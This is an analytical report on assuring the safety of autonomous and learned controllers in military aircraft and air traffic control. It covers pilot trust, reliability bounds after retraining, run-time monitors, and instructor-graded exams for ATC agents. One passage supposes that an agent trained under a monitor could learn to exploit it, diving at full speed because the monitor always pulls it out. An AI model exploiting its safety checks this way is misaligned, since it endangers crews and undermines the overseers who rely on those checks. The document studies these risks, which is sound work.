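DARPA presented ACE as a programme about trust, and its officials used the word in two senses. In Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024), Valpiani defined it as an agent achieving the aims of a practice fight while complying with the established norms of safe and ethical flying. He added that the agents had sometimes behaved in ways the testers did not expect. Testers can use flight data to check whether an agent complied with a norm, so trust in this sense bears directly on safety.

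The other sense of trust concerns the human pilot's state of mind. DARPA wants a pilot to be able to manage the wider battle while an agent flies the aircraft, which won't work if the pilot keeps checking on the agent. The University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory studied this in L-29s, two-seat jet trainers with cockpit sensors that record the pilot's physiological responses. According to *Automating Flight Control*, the AI generated control inputs and a safety pilot carried them out, while researchers tracked where the other pilot's head and eyes were pointed. Frequent glances out of the window, away from the battle-management task, suggested that the pilot did not trust the agent.

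The laboratory wanted to know whether pilots trust the AI or take over from it when appropriate, according to the Corridor Business Journal's *UI flight expert briefs DARPA on AI in aerial combat*. Tracking pilots' gaze has an advantage over a questionnaire, because pilots may say they are confident and still keep looking outside. But gaze doesn't measure how reliable the agent is. Pilots can stop checking because the agent is reliable, because the other task is absorbing, or because nothing has gone wrong yet.

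*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) reports a later experiment, partly funded through ACE, in which pilots did combat-related tasks during live manoeuvres while a simulated autonomous agent appeared to be in control. A new system for directing the pilots' attention was on for some tasks and off for others. With it on, the pilots performed better, had a lower workload and trusted the autonomy more. The system helped the pilots divide their attention but did not improve the agent's flying. If trust can rise in this way, high trust is not evidence that an agent is safe.

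According to *Automating Flight Control*, DARPA was looking at "miles per disengagement", a measure from self-driving cars, as a model for its own metrics. A safety pilot who trusts the agent may watch it less closely and tolerate more before disconnecting it, so the number of disconnections could fall and make the agent look safer even if it hasn't changed.

The Iowa research is still useful for designing a cockpit in which a human serves as the backup, because that pilot needs to be looking at the right moment. It helps make the pilot and agent safer together if someone measures the agent's reliability separately, since a pilot's trust is well calibrated only if it matches that reliability.

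Senior officials also flew in the aircraft to show their confidence. Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall sat in the front seat in May 2024 and did not touch the controls, according to the U.S. Air Force's *SECAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB*. His flight was good publicity for the programme, but one more uneventful flight adds little statistical evidence of safety.

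### How flight differed from simulation

After the first flights, Hefron reported no major issues but "some differences" from the simulated results. Valpiani later described "many deviations", and Shield AI acknowledges in its case study that simulation and flight do not match one-to-one. None of them gives the size of any difference, so outsiders cannot tell whether the simulator was off by 1% or 30%, or whether its errors were conservative.

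The 2023 dogfights differed most clearly from AlphaDogfight in what the agent knew about its opponent. In AlphaDogfight, the agent had perfect information. In the 2023 dogfights, both aircraft carried pods that shared their positions and movements over a data link. Hefron told The War Zone that these data were noisier than in a simulation. A real enemy would not transmit its position, and the X-62A had no sensors that could track a close opponent in every direction.

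According to Search, the agent's task was much simpler because the opponent reported its own state, which takes fewer than 100 numbers, whereas real sensors can produce megabits of data per second that other software must process before an agent can use it. Valpiani defended the approach as a way to isolate variables, so that testers could understand the aircraft's performance before adding sensors. This is sensible test practice, but it means the 2023 flights support claims only about fights in which the opponent reports its own position.

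### Evading simulated missiles

In autumn 2025 the Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin flew a project called Have Remy, which they revealed in February 2026. Its agents had to evade a simulated surface-to-air missile. The designers tried to deal with the sim-to-real gap by varying the simulator's physics at random during training, a method called domain randomisation. An agent trained this way cannot rely on one exact model of the aircraft, and the designers hope that the real aircraft's behaviour will lie within the range of variations.

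Captain Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, told Aerospace America that Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents. The best progressed through increasingly realistic simulators, and at least five reached the aircraft for about six flights. The crew took off, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and handed over control. They took it back when the agent had escaped, been hit or exceeded a safety limit. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points and robust transfer from simulation to flight. According to Autonomy Global's *Burning Down the Miracles*, the agents pulled just under 6 g, at the aircraft's limit, and the pilots did not have to intervene.

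The agents mostly did what the crews expected, such as rolling the aircraft upside down and pulling. But one agent turned left by banking right and pushing the nose away, which lifted the crew out of their seats. This surprised Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer on board, even though he had taught AI at the school and worked on the project, and the students had already watched the agents rehearse in a simulator. The manoeuvre was not necessarily unsafe, and it may even have been a good way to evade a missile. But it was a failure of predictability, which would matter more to a wingman flying close by.

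The participants wanted to know whether agents would behave in flight as they had in simulation, and they concluded that the agents did. Evading the missiles was not the goal, and in some scenarios it was impossible. Lockheed Martin also tried out software that monitors how closely an agent's performance in the air matches its performance in simulation. A certifier would want this comparison, but the company has published no error figures from it.

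### Intercepts with a real sensor

A campaign called HAVE HEAT, which ended in April 2026, removed the most artificial feature of the 2023 dogfights. The X-62A tracked a real T-38 jet with Lockheed Martin's Legion Pod, an infrared sensor already in service on crewed fighters. An agent used the sensor's data to steer the X-62A into position for an intercept. Lockheed Martin (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. An Air Force spokesman says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* that the AI locked onto the targets itself, which human operators had done in earlier tests.

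This is progress on the sim-to-real gap because the agent had to work with whatever data the sensor provided. Search points out that infrared sensors can lose a target with too little contrast against the sky, a problem no data link had.

The count of 27 intercepts is harder to interpret because Lockheed Martin does not give the number of attempts, which is needed to calculate a success rate. If there were 27 independent attempts and all succeeded, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 10.5%. But intercepts on the same flight share the weather, crew and sensor condition, so they are not fully independent. If the eight flights are the independent units, the bound is 31%. Both bounds apply to failures to intercept, not to flying dangerously close to the T-38.

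### Why retraining restarts the count

The X-62A can be loaded with a new agent within minutes. Valpiani said that engineers uploaded changes while the aircraft waited to take off, and that crews switched between versions of an agent in the air. This is a great advantage for development but a serious problem for counting safe flights, because the flights may not all test the same version.

Suppose that one version of a controller has a failure probability of p₁ per flight and completes n₁ flights without a failure. Engineers retrain it, and the new version, with failure probability p₂, completes n₂ more. The probability of the whole clean record is

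(1 − p₁)^n₁ × (1 − p₂)^n₂.

If the old version was perfect, p₁ is zero and the first factor equals one, however large n₁ is. The old flights then place no limit on p₂. Only the n₂ flights since retraining count towards the bound for the new version, unless we assume that p₁ and p₂ are related.

Four developers supplied agents for the ACE flights. If each had flown a single, unchanging agent on five of the 21 flights, the upper bound for each agent would be 45% rather than 13%. A version that flew only once has a bound of 95%, so its clean record is almost no evidence of safety. If Have Remy's 100 test points were all independent and free of failures, they would give a bound of 3% for one agent, or 14% for each of five agents if spread evenly among them.

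Relying on the old version's record may be a mistake even when the engineers have good reason to think that the new version is better. Assessors of other critical systems face the same question. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) studied the case in which an assessor is certain that the new software is more reliable than the old. They found that treating the new version as only equal to the old one, which seems cautious, can still give predictions that are too optimistic.

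Suppose, for example, that there is an even chance that the old controller never fails and an even chance that it fails on half its flights. The new controller is also perfect in the first case but fails on only 1% of flights in the second, so it is never worse. After the new controller completes 100 flights without a failure, an assessor who had applied the old controller's odds to it would be virtually certain that it is perfect, because a controller that fails half the time would almost never complete 100 flights without failing. But a controller that fails on 1% of flights has a 37% chance of doing so, so the correct probability that the new controller is imperfect is still 27%. Retraining made any failures rarer, and so harder to find by testing.

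Developers of self-driving cars also update their software during testing. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, analysed 51 months of Waymo's road tests and fitted trends to how often human drivers took over. Such a trend can show that development is making progress. But *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns that reliability may not improve with every update, so each version still needs some road testing of its own.

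Some evidence survives retraining. What the testers learned about the airframe, the data link and the simulator's errors remains valid, as do tests of the safety trips if the trips stay the same. Developers can also run a new version through every old simulated scenario overnight. Strictly, though, the controller's count of safe flights goes back to zero. The pilots' correction to the gun approach probably made the agent safer, but it also made the earlier flights weaker evidence about the agent that flew next.

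### Is there a route to certification?

In April 2024, Valpiani said there was no pathway to flight certification for an aircraft controlled by machine learning, according to Breaking Defense. Lockheed Martin's page *X-62A VISTA* has since listed creating AI certification standards as one of the aircraft's purposes.

The US military has since updated its general airworthiness criteria in a new edition of the handbook, MIL-HDBK-516D, published on 29 May 2026. According to a notice from the consultancy Dayton Aerospace, *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2026), the new edition separates the checks an aircraft needs before flight testing from those that remain before operational use. That distinction suits an aircraft like the X-62A, which may be safe enough to test with two pilots on board long before its agent is fit to fly alone. The notice mentions no new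 method for judging learned controllers.

At a panel in July 2026, Air Force Colonel Paul Tinker argued for "certifying the pipeline, not the product", as the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *LCID 2026* (2026) reports. He was speaking about military software in general. Applied to learned controllers, this would mean approving the process of training and testing, so that each retrained version would not need a new certificate.

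The statistical sample would then consist of controller versions instead of flights. To show with 95% confidence that a pipeline produces an unacceptable controller less than 5% of the time, a developer would need 59 independently trained versions, all of them acceptable. The developer would still need a way to establish that each version was acceptable, which is the original problem. The panel also favoured lighter treatment for non-critical software, but a controller that flies a fighter is critical.

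There therefore still appears to be no approved way to certify the learned controller itself. The X-62A and the VENOM F-16s are still test aircraft. DARPA (2026) announced in July that the F-16s had begun flying under an agent's control with human supervision.

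## Run-time monitors that can overrule the controller

There is no approved way to certify a learned controller, so engineers can try to certify a simpler run-time monitor instead. This is separate software that watches the controller in operation and overrides it when the aircraft nears a safety limit. The approach is called run-time assurance. Because the controller itself stays unproven, the case for safety depends on the monitor and on a fallback, such as levelling the wings and climbing. Engineers can analyse both by ordinary methods.

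The idea of a monitor that can overrule the controller is older than the current interest in machine learning. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace it to the simplex architecture, a 1998 proposal in which a simple, dependable controller protects a high-performance one. They warn that run-time assurance is commonly misread as certifying the complicated controller, when it only limits what that controller can do to the aircraft. The authority approves the operation as a whole.

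A run-time monitor could make it easier to approve a retrained controller. Each new version of an X-62A agent started its count of safe flights from zero, but a monitor that doesn't depend on the controller's inner workings can stay the same when the network changes. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) lists as one benefit of run-time assurance that developers can upgrade the unproven part after the first certification with less repeated paperwork.

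### How a monitor intervenes

ASTM International, a standards body, wrote the run-time assurance standard usually known as F3269 mainly for uncrewed aircraft. The unproven part of the system can be a neural network, a commercial product with no development records, or even a human pilot.

In each cycle, one component first discards impossible sensor readings, such as a compass heading of 500 degrees, and checks the others for consistency. The monitor then predicts whether the aircraft is about to leave its safe limits. Its trigger threshold is inside those limits because intervention takes time. An aircraft descending at 300 feet per second loses 300 feet if the monitor needs one second to detect the problem and switch controllers, and it loses more height during the pull-up.

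When the aircraft crosses the threshold, the monitor switches to the fallback, which tries to bring the aircraft back to normal conditions. Once the unproven controller's commands are acceptable again, the monitor can hand control back. The designer has to prevent "chattering", in which control passes rapidly back and forth between the two. If the fallback can't bring the aircraft back inside the threshold, the aircraft may keep flying safely between the threshold and the limit. The standard counts crossing the limit as a failure of the whole run-time assurance system, whatever the controller did to cause it.

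A designer must also work out the conditions in which the aircraft is protected. The standard defines this coverage as the set of conditions in which some monitor can detect misbehaviour and some fallback can keep the aircraft safe. Suppose a monitor detects dangerous dives at any speed, but the fallback, an automatic pull-up, works only above 200 knots. Slow dives are then outside the coverage, and the designer must keep the aircraft from operating there. This restriction can considerably shrink the controller's operating envelope, the range of conditions in which it may fly.

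Nagarajan and colleagues, who include staff from the US Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing, explain that the monitor, switch and fallback need the level of assurance that the controller would have needed without them. The certification work therefore shifts from the controller to this software, which engineers can keep short and write by hand.

### The X-62A's safety trips

The X-62A had this kind of protection long before it carried a learned controller. According to The Air Current, an aviation news publication, engineers proved its safety trips, which monitor more than 200 limits, in the late 1990s. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. The 2022 upgrade that let the aircraft run machine-learning agents left the trips unchanged.

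Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, was a safety pilot for those agents. He called them "completely unproven robots" but said that every test had been "low risk", which in flight testing means that it added no risk beyond that of normally flying an F-16. He could say both because he relied on the trips and the pilots for safety. A much worse agent could have received the same rating, as long as the trips caught its mistakes in time.

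The low-risk rating does not apply to an aircraft with nobody on board, because it relies on a human to take over and fly the aircraft home after the monitor trips. ASTM allows a human to serve as the fallback, but an uncrewed fighter would need an automatic fallback that can continue the flight safely.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a monitor in operational use that can overrule a human pilot. Even a licensed pilot can become disoriented or lose consciousness in a hard turn. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map, pulls the aircraft up if a crash is imminent, and returns control once the path is clear. ASTM uses such a system as a worked example of run-time assurance, treating the pilot as the unproven component.

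Popular Science describes two F-16 pilots who passed out over a Nevada test range. The system took over at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and 4,000 feet in the other. Both pilots woke during the pull-up and helped complete the recovery. By 2 December 2026 the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to a Lockheed Martin executive quoted in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*.

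That is about one aircraft a year since the system entered service in 2014. It is good evidence that a monitor can prevent accidents without detecting why the pilot is flying toward the ground. But a count of saves can't give a failure rate, because it leaves out the times the system acted needlessly or failed to act.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground and says that the collision avoidance system can prevent 98% of these. On those figures, a monitor that prevents nearly all deaths from the main hazard would still leave more than a quarter of F-16 fatalities.

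### Control barrier functions

Auto GCAS lets the pilot fly normally until the last moment and then takes over completely. The 2021 tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* contrasts such switching with filters that modify a command gradually. Many filters use a control barrier function. Ames, Xu and colleagues developed this method with cars in mind in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016).

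Let h be the margin to a limit, positive on the safe side and zero at the limit. The monitor restricts how fast the margin may shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) uses this form and has the filter choose, from the commands that satisfy the condition, the one closest to what the controller requested. If the condition always holds, the margin after t seconds is at least its starting value times e^(−αt). It can get closer and closer to zero but never becomes negative.

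Suppose the limit is a minimum altitude and the controller commands the descent rate directly. The margin h is then the height above the floor, and the condition caps the descent rate at αh. At 2,000 feet above the floor, with α = 0.1 per second, the aircraft may descend at up to 200 feet per second, so the monitor passes a request for 150 feet per second unchanged. At 1,000 feet, the monitor cuts the same request to 100 feet per second. An aircraft that started at 2,000 feet and always descended as fast as the monitor allowed would be 736 feet above the floor after ten seconds and about 100 feet above it after thirty.

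With a larger α, the monitor interferes less, but the aircraft must pull up harder later. An aircraft that descends at exactly the permitted rate αh must reduce that rate by α²h every second. With α = 0.1 at 2,000 feet, this requires an upward acceleration of 20 feet per second squared, or about 0.6 g on top of the 1 g of level flight. With α = 0.5, it would require more than 15 g, far more than a pilot can withstand.

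The hard part is finding an h that is a valid barrier function for a real aircraft, because in every state some command within the aircraft's physical limits must satisfy the condition. The simple case avoids this difficulty by assuming that the descent rate can change instantly.

### The Guardrails flight tests

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, avoid the difficulty by calculating the margin from a planned escape. Their monitor, Guardrails, repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a level 180-degree turn immediately. The smallest margin along that predicted path becomes h, so a positive h means that the turn would keep the aircraft within its limits. Guardrails then blends two commands:

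(1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × escape command, with λ = e^(−βh).

λ is close to zero far from any limit, where the pilot is in control, and rises to one at the limit, where the escape manoeuvre fully replaces the pilot's command. The constant β sets how early the blending begins. This method does not enforce dh/dt ≥ −αh directly, but it rests on the same theory, and its designers have proved that the modelled aircraft stays safe whatever the pilot commands.

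Guardrails flew on the X-62A between 9 and 20 September 2024, covering 14 test points in five flights. A human pilot rather than a learned controller flew the aircraft and was told to push against the limits deliberately. These limits included a geofence, a virtual boundary around the permitted airspace.

| Limits | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | The commanded g stayed within the limits, but the measured g overshot by a fraction of a g |
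| Floor at 18,700 feet, ceiling at 22,700 feet | Tried to climb through the ceiling, then to descend through the floor | Both limits held, with mild bouncing |
| Geofence | Flew straight at it, then tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards it | The aircraft flew along the boundary without crossing it |
| Geofence, floor and g limits together | Attacked repeatedly for ten minutes | Geofence and floor held, with slight overshoots in g |

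Singletary and colleagues count all 14 points as successes. If the points were independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 19%. If only the five flights were independent, it would be 45%. The designers rely more on the proof than on the count, which is reasonable, but the overshoots show a limit of the proof. Guardrails enforced the g limits by simply capping the command, and the aircraft exceeded the cap because its actuators respond in a more complicated way than the monitor's model assumes. If 4 g had been a true safety limit, each overshoot would count as a failure under ASTM's definition. A slightly lower cap would probably have prevented the overshoots, and the designers suggest adding such a margin.

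The sim-to-real gap therefore affects the monitor as well as the controller. The Guardrails model treats the aircraft as a single point in still air whose nose always points where it is going. Singletary and colleagues cite drones and walking robots that stayed safe under monitors with even cruder models, so the simplification is defensible, but the formal guarantee applies only to the model, not to the real aircraft.

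Testing with a human pilot is useful because someone who tries for minutes to break through a floor probably challenges the monitor more often than a competent controller would. But a learned controller may challenge the monitor in different ways. The AlphaDogfight agents could change their commands 50 times a second, and an agent trained with a monitor in place could learn to rely on it, for example by diving at full speed because the monitor always pulls it out.

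*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a neural network with a related monitor in simulation. The network flew a detailed model of the X-62A towards another aircraft, and the monitor had to command the evasive manoeuvre. The test does not show how the network and monitor would behave in real flight.

### Hazards outside the monitor's reach

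During some of the Guardrails tests, the aircraft lost speed rapidly. The monitor had no limit on how steeply the nose could point or on the wing's angle to the airflow. Either limit might have helped, and the designers propose adding both, along with protection against collisions with nearby aircraft, which was also missing. Test flights are a good way to find such omissions, but only if someone encounters the hazard. In an unseen scenario, a monitor helps only if the aircraft eventually breaches one of the limits already written into it.

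The monitor must also be able to detect the breach, and it can fail to do so if it shares a weakness with the learned controller, such as dependence on the same computer. In January 2026 a Taiwanese F-16V disappeared off the island's east coast after its pilot, Captain Hsin Po-yi, reported a mission computer fault. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* reports that the fault kept him from seeing his flight path or determining his altitude. The aircraft did not yet have Auto GCAS, but a former F-16 instructor, Huang Yang-te, pointed out in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) that the system takes its data from the same computer and would not have worked if that computer had failed.

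A monitor can also intervene when it should not. Suppose it checks the aircraft 50 times a second, and each check independently has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm. With 180,000 checks an hour, it would interrupt a safe flight about once every five and a half hours. In close formation, an unnecessary pull-up could itself cause a collision. ASTM tells designers to specify an acceptable false-alarm rate, but raising the threshold for intervening to reduce false alarms leaves less time to respond to real danger.

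Gradual filters also have side effects. The bouncing at the altitude floor came from Guardrails rapidly shifting authority between the pilot and the escape manoeuvre. The designers could have reduced it by taking more control from the pilot, but they prioritised the pilot's authority. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses unwanted resting points, endless cycles and unbounded trajectories. A filtered vehicle might, for instance, stop permanently in front of an obstacle it should have driven around.

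None of these monitors checks tactics, so a fighter could attack a friendly aircraft without triggering them if it stayed above the floor, inside the geofence and below 4 g. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) demonstrates a milder version of the problem in simulated cars, using faulty orders that led them to skip checkpoints, enter restricted areas or use up their fuel budget, usually without any danger of a crash. In 108 runs for each design, the monitors that checked only for driving hazards detected none of these faults. A standard switching monitor left the mission success rate at 44%, the same as with no monitor. One that also checked the mission's rules raised it to 73%, though it detected only 59% of the faults.

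Writing down more rules therefore helps, and one could add rules about weapons, but these would be harder to enforce than rules about restricted areas. A simple program can check an aircraft's position against a restricted area's coordinates. To enforce "fire only at hostile aircraft", the monitor would need its own reliable way to tell which aircraft are hostile, which is among the hardest parts of the controller's task. This might require a learned component, which someone would then have to certify. Colonel Valpiani told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the X-62A's autonomy builds on efforts such as the F-16's collision avoidance, but that air combat is much more complex than avoiding hazards.

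### The defenders' reply

Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) accepts that a learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but argues that the surrounding architecture keeps this from affecting safety. When the hazard is well defined, a monitor can make a low crash rate easier to demonstrate. If a controller heads for the ground once in 100 flight hours, and the monitor fails on one such occasion in 10,000, the aircraft will hit the ground about once in a million hours. Showing this directly would take about three million flight hours without a crash. Supporting the monitor's failure rate would take about 30,000 challenges without a failure, which engineers can stage in a simulator.

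The multiplication is valid only if the monitor's failure rate holds in the situations this particular controller creates. If a faulty altimeter reading makes the controller command a dive and also hides the dive from the monitor, both will fail together. Retraining can also change the way the controller approaches a limit, and so the monitor's failure rate, even if the controller approaches the limit less often. A proof that covers every possible command is stronger evidence here than a success rate from sampled attacks, if the model and the sensor data are accurate.

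Defenders of run-time monitors can answer the complaint that monitors miss bad tactics by saying that other methods must deal with those. ASTM itself says that designers should not use run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed controller. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, combine several layers of testing and monitoring. A learned controller goes through simulator and hardware tests much like those for the X-62A's agents before it reaches orbit. In flight, safety guardrails enforce hard limits, while an "AI watchdog" checks the neural network's internal activity for signs that its performance is about to decline. The watchdog addresses a weakness of ordinary monitors, which react only when the spacecraft itself approaches a limit.

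Hobbs and colleagues' case study is a controller that was trained by reinforcement learning to turn a spacecraft and went from simulation to a test in orbit. The case is more relevant to learned controllers than the Guardrails flights, which a person flew, but the task was forgiving. They note that pointing a spacecraft the wrong way can threaten its power or communications, and that these risks are manageable compared with those of controlling where it goes.

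They also describe a "trust gap" in which operators will not trust autonomous systems that have had too little testing, and systems that nobody trusts get few chances to be tested. Monitors are a good way to address this gap, as the X-62A's safety trips showed. The case for using monitors to replace the safety pilot is weaker, because the aircraft would then be protected only from hazards that the designers had listed and for which they had built an automatic escape.

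## Examining air traffic control agents like human trainees

A run-time monitor enforces limits that somebody has written down. Much of what makes an air traffic controller safe, such as planning ahead and leaving room for mistakes, is hard to express as a limit, so training colleges rely on instructors to judge it. In Project Bluebird, a research partnership between NATS (the UK's main air traffic service), the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, college instructors graded two software agents with the exam that human trainees take. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) call this method Machine Basic Training in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*.

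Neither agent was a learned controller, but the exam is still relevant to learned controllers because it accepts any agent that can send instructions to the simulator. It is also one of the few cases in which somebody measured how much the expert assessors agreed with each other.

### The course and the exam

New trainees at NATS spend five months on Area Basic, a course that follows UK regulations on controller training. They learn to control traffic in Medway, a fictional block of airspace, and practise in about 30 simulator exercises with an instructor's help. In 15 workshops, working controllers and instructors helped the Bluebird team decide which parts of the course a machine could reasonably take.

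Developers can run an agent on the practice exercises as often as they like, but the exam exercises stay hidden, as they do for people. The exam is three half-hour simulated sessions. An instructor watches each session, writes a report and grades each competency as not, partly, mostly or fully achieved. A certified assessor then considers all the reports together and marks each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in every competency to pass. There is no fixed pass mark, and the assessor will usually forgive a small isolated error but not a repeated one.

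The agents were examined on four competencies: safety, controlling (giving aircraft effective instructions), planning, and coordination (handing aircraft to the next sector at the agreed place and height). The designers left out communication and "human factors", on which human trainees are also graded. Human factors include a trainee's attitude and resilience after a mistake.

### The two candidates

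The first agent, Hawk, follows rules that its developers drew from training materials and interviews with experts. One set of rules keeps aircraft apart, and another shortens their routes and gets them to their cruising height sooner. The second agent, Falcon, represents each aircraft's plan as a series of waypoints and heights. It adjusts the plans with an evolutionary search until it finds a set that is safe and efficient and meets the agreed exit conditions.

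Bluebird has also produced learned agents. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) reports five mature agents, including some trained by reinforcement learning, but only Hawk and Falcon took the exam. The learned agents may have been far from ready for it, since *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes Bluebird experiments with only one or two aircraft at a time in a simplified sector.

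### Checking the simulator against the college's

The exam ran on BluebirdDT, a simulator that the partners built with data from more than 20 million flights. For the exam, BluebirdDT imitates the college's simulator so that each exercise presents the conflicts its author intended. To check the imitation, the team fed the instructions from logs of trainees' sessions into BluebirdDT and measured how far each aircraft deviated from its counterpart in the log.

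College instructors suggested tolerances of 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and five flight levels, or 500 feet, vertically. They thought that smaller errors were unlikely to create or remove a conflict.

| Exam exercise | Trainee sessions compared | Aircraft within tolerance | Mean horizontal error | Mean vertical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 100% | 0.25 nautical miles | 10 feet |
| 2 | 16 | 97.9% | 0.26 nautical miles | 32 feet |
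| 3 | 12 | 92.1% | 0.17 nautical miles | 37 feet |

The tolerances are generous. Controllers must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, so if two aircraft each drifted 2.5 miles towards the other, their errors would add up to the whole horizontal minimum. But the average errors were much smaller, and the team checked the aircraft outside the tolerances by hand to confirm that they did not change the conflicts.

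This is good evidence that BluebirdDT reproduces the college's exam, but it compares one simulator with another. It does not show whether BluebirdDT matches real traffic, for which the team uses a different model of aircraft performance. For descending Boeing 737-800s, Pepper and colleagues report an average error of 566 feet per minute in the rate of descent, compared with 1,009 for a standard industry model. If it persisted, an error of that size would amount to the entire vertical minimum in less than two minutes. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, set out the evidence needed to accept the simulator for training and testing agents, but say they do not yet claim to have assured it for that use.

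### Why both agents failed on safety

Both agents took the exam in January 2025. The developers then revised Hawk, which took it again in August.

| Attempt | Competencies marked satisfactory | Competencies marked unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January | None | All four |
| Hawk, August | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

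The assessor commented that Falcon had no losses of separation in any exercise and that Hawk maintained separation throughout, so the safety grades did not come from aircraft getting too close. A test that counted losses of separation would have found none for either agent.

They failed because the course requires controllers to *ensure* separation, which means their instructions must keep aircraft apart even if no further instructions follow. Suppose one airliner needs to climb through the height of another whose path it will cross. A controller could clear the whole climb at once, expecting the first aircraft to be well above the second before they reach the crossing point. The safer method is to clear the climb only to 1,000 feet below the other aircraft, then clear the rest once the two have passed. Both methods keep the aircraft apart if the pilot responds promptly and climbs at the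 usual rate, but the safer one also does so if the climb is slow or the radio fails.

The assessor noted six occasions when Hawk failed to ensure separation, and one unsafe clearance for which Hawk gave the necessary headings only afterwards. The comments on Falcon include "multiple scenarios where safety was not ensured".

If Hawk's six failures came from one 90-minute set of three exercises, it was relying on luck about four times an hour. If that luck ran out once in every 10,000 times, Hawk would put aircraft in danger about once in 2,500 hours. Waiting for a loss of separation could therefore take thousands of hours to reveal a habit that the instructors found in one set of exercises.

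The pilots who flew with the X-62A's agents also noticed a fault that the entry standards had missed. The NATS instructors, however, were applying a standard that the college had defined before anyone built the agents, so their finding was more than a feeling that something looked wrong.

The written reports also helped the developers. In January, the assessor found three cases in which Hawk's aircraft missed their agreed exit heights. The developers gave those heights more priority, and in August every aircraft reached its height. They also changed Hawk to detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance, and its planning grade rose. Pepper and colleagues describe the August result as close to a passing grade. That is true by the number of competencies, since Hawk lacked only one, but a certifier would care about that competency most.

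In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by the air traffic services association CANSO, NATS researcher Richard Cannon blames one agent's first-round failure on processing power rather than on its logic. The developers had limited how far ahead the agent could plan so that it could keep up with the exam in real time. Cannon's diagnosis may be right for a developer, who can now speed up the code instead of redesigning the agent. An examiner still has to fail the agent, because aircraft keep moving while the software computes.

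### What three exercises leave open

Three exercises without a loss of separation give a zero-failure bound of 63%. A satisfactory safety grade from the assessor would not have lowered this bound, because the grade does not change the number of exercises.

Hawk's second attempt may also have been easier than its first. Carvell and colleagues refer to a single set of three assessment exercises, which suggests that Hawk took the same three twice. Between the attempts, the developers had read detailed reports on its mistakes in those exercises. Some of the improvement may therefore be specific to them, and testing Hawk on new exercises would show how much.

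Software could extend the instructors' work, because the rule about further instructions is precise enough to check automatically, at least in part. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes another rule-based Bluebird agent, Mallard, which is designed to simulate its plans before acting on them. In one simulation, communication fails and every aircraft follows its last instruction for 15 minutes. Mallard rejects the plan if aircraft would come too close to each other in that time. Mallard has not yet taken the exam, but a test program could apply the same check to any agent's instructions.

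BluebirdDT can run a single sector at about 50 times real speed. At that rate, 3,000 half-hour exercises would take 30 hours, and a clean record would lower the bound to 0.1% if the exercises were independent and resembled real traffic. No instructor could watch 1,500 hours of simulated control. Instructors could reasonably discover what can go wrong, while software counts how often it does. The count would still miss any bad habit that no instructor had noticed.

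### How far the instructors agreed

An expert's grade is unreliable if another expert would have given a different one, so Carvell and colleagues tested whether instructors agreed. They showed college instructors replays of 19 sessions, some controlled by human trainees and some by agents. At least seven instructors graded each session independently.

The team reports two measures of inter-rater agreement. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, compares the order in which two instructors rank the same performances. If there are n performances and no ties, and d is the difference between the two ranks that a performance receives, then

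ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

The rank correlation between two instructors is 1 if their orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. It averaged 0.59 across pairs of instructors. With 19 sessions and no ties, two rankings with this correlation would typically place the same session about five places apart, compared with nearly eight for unrelated rankings.

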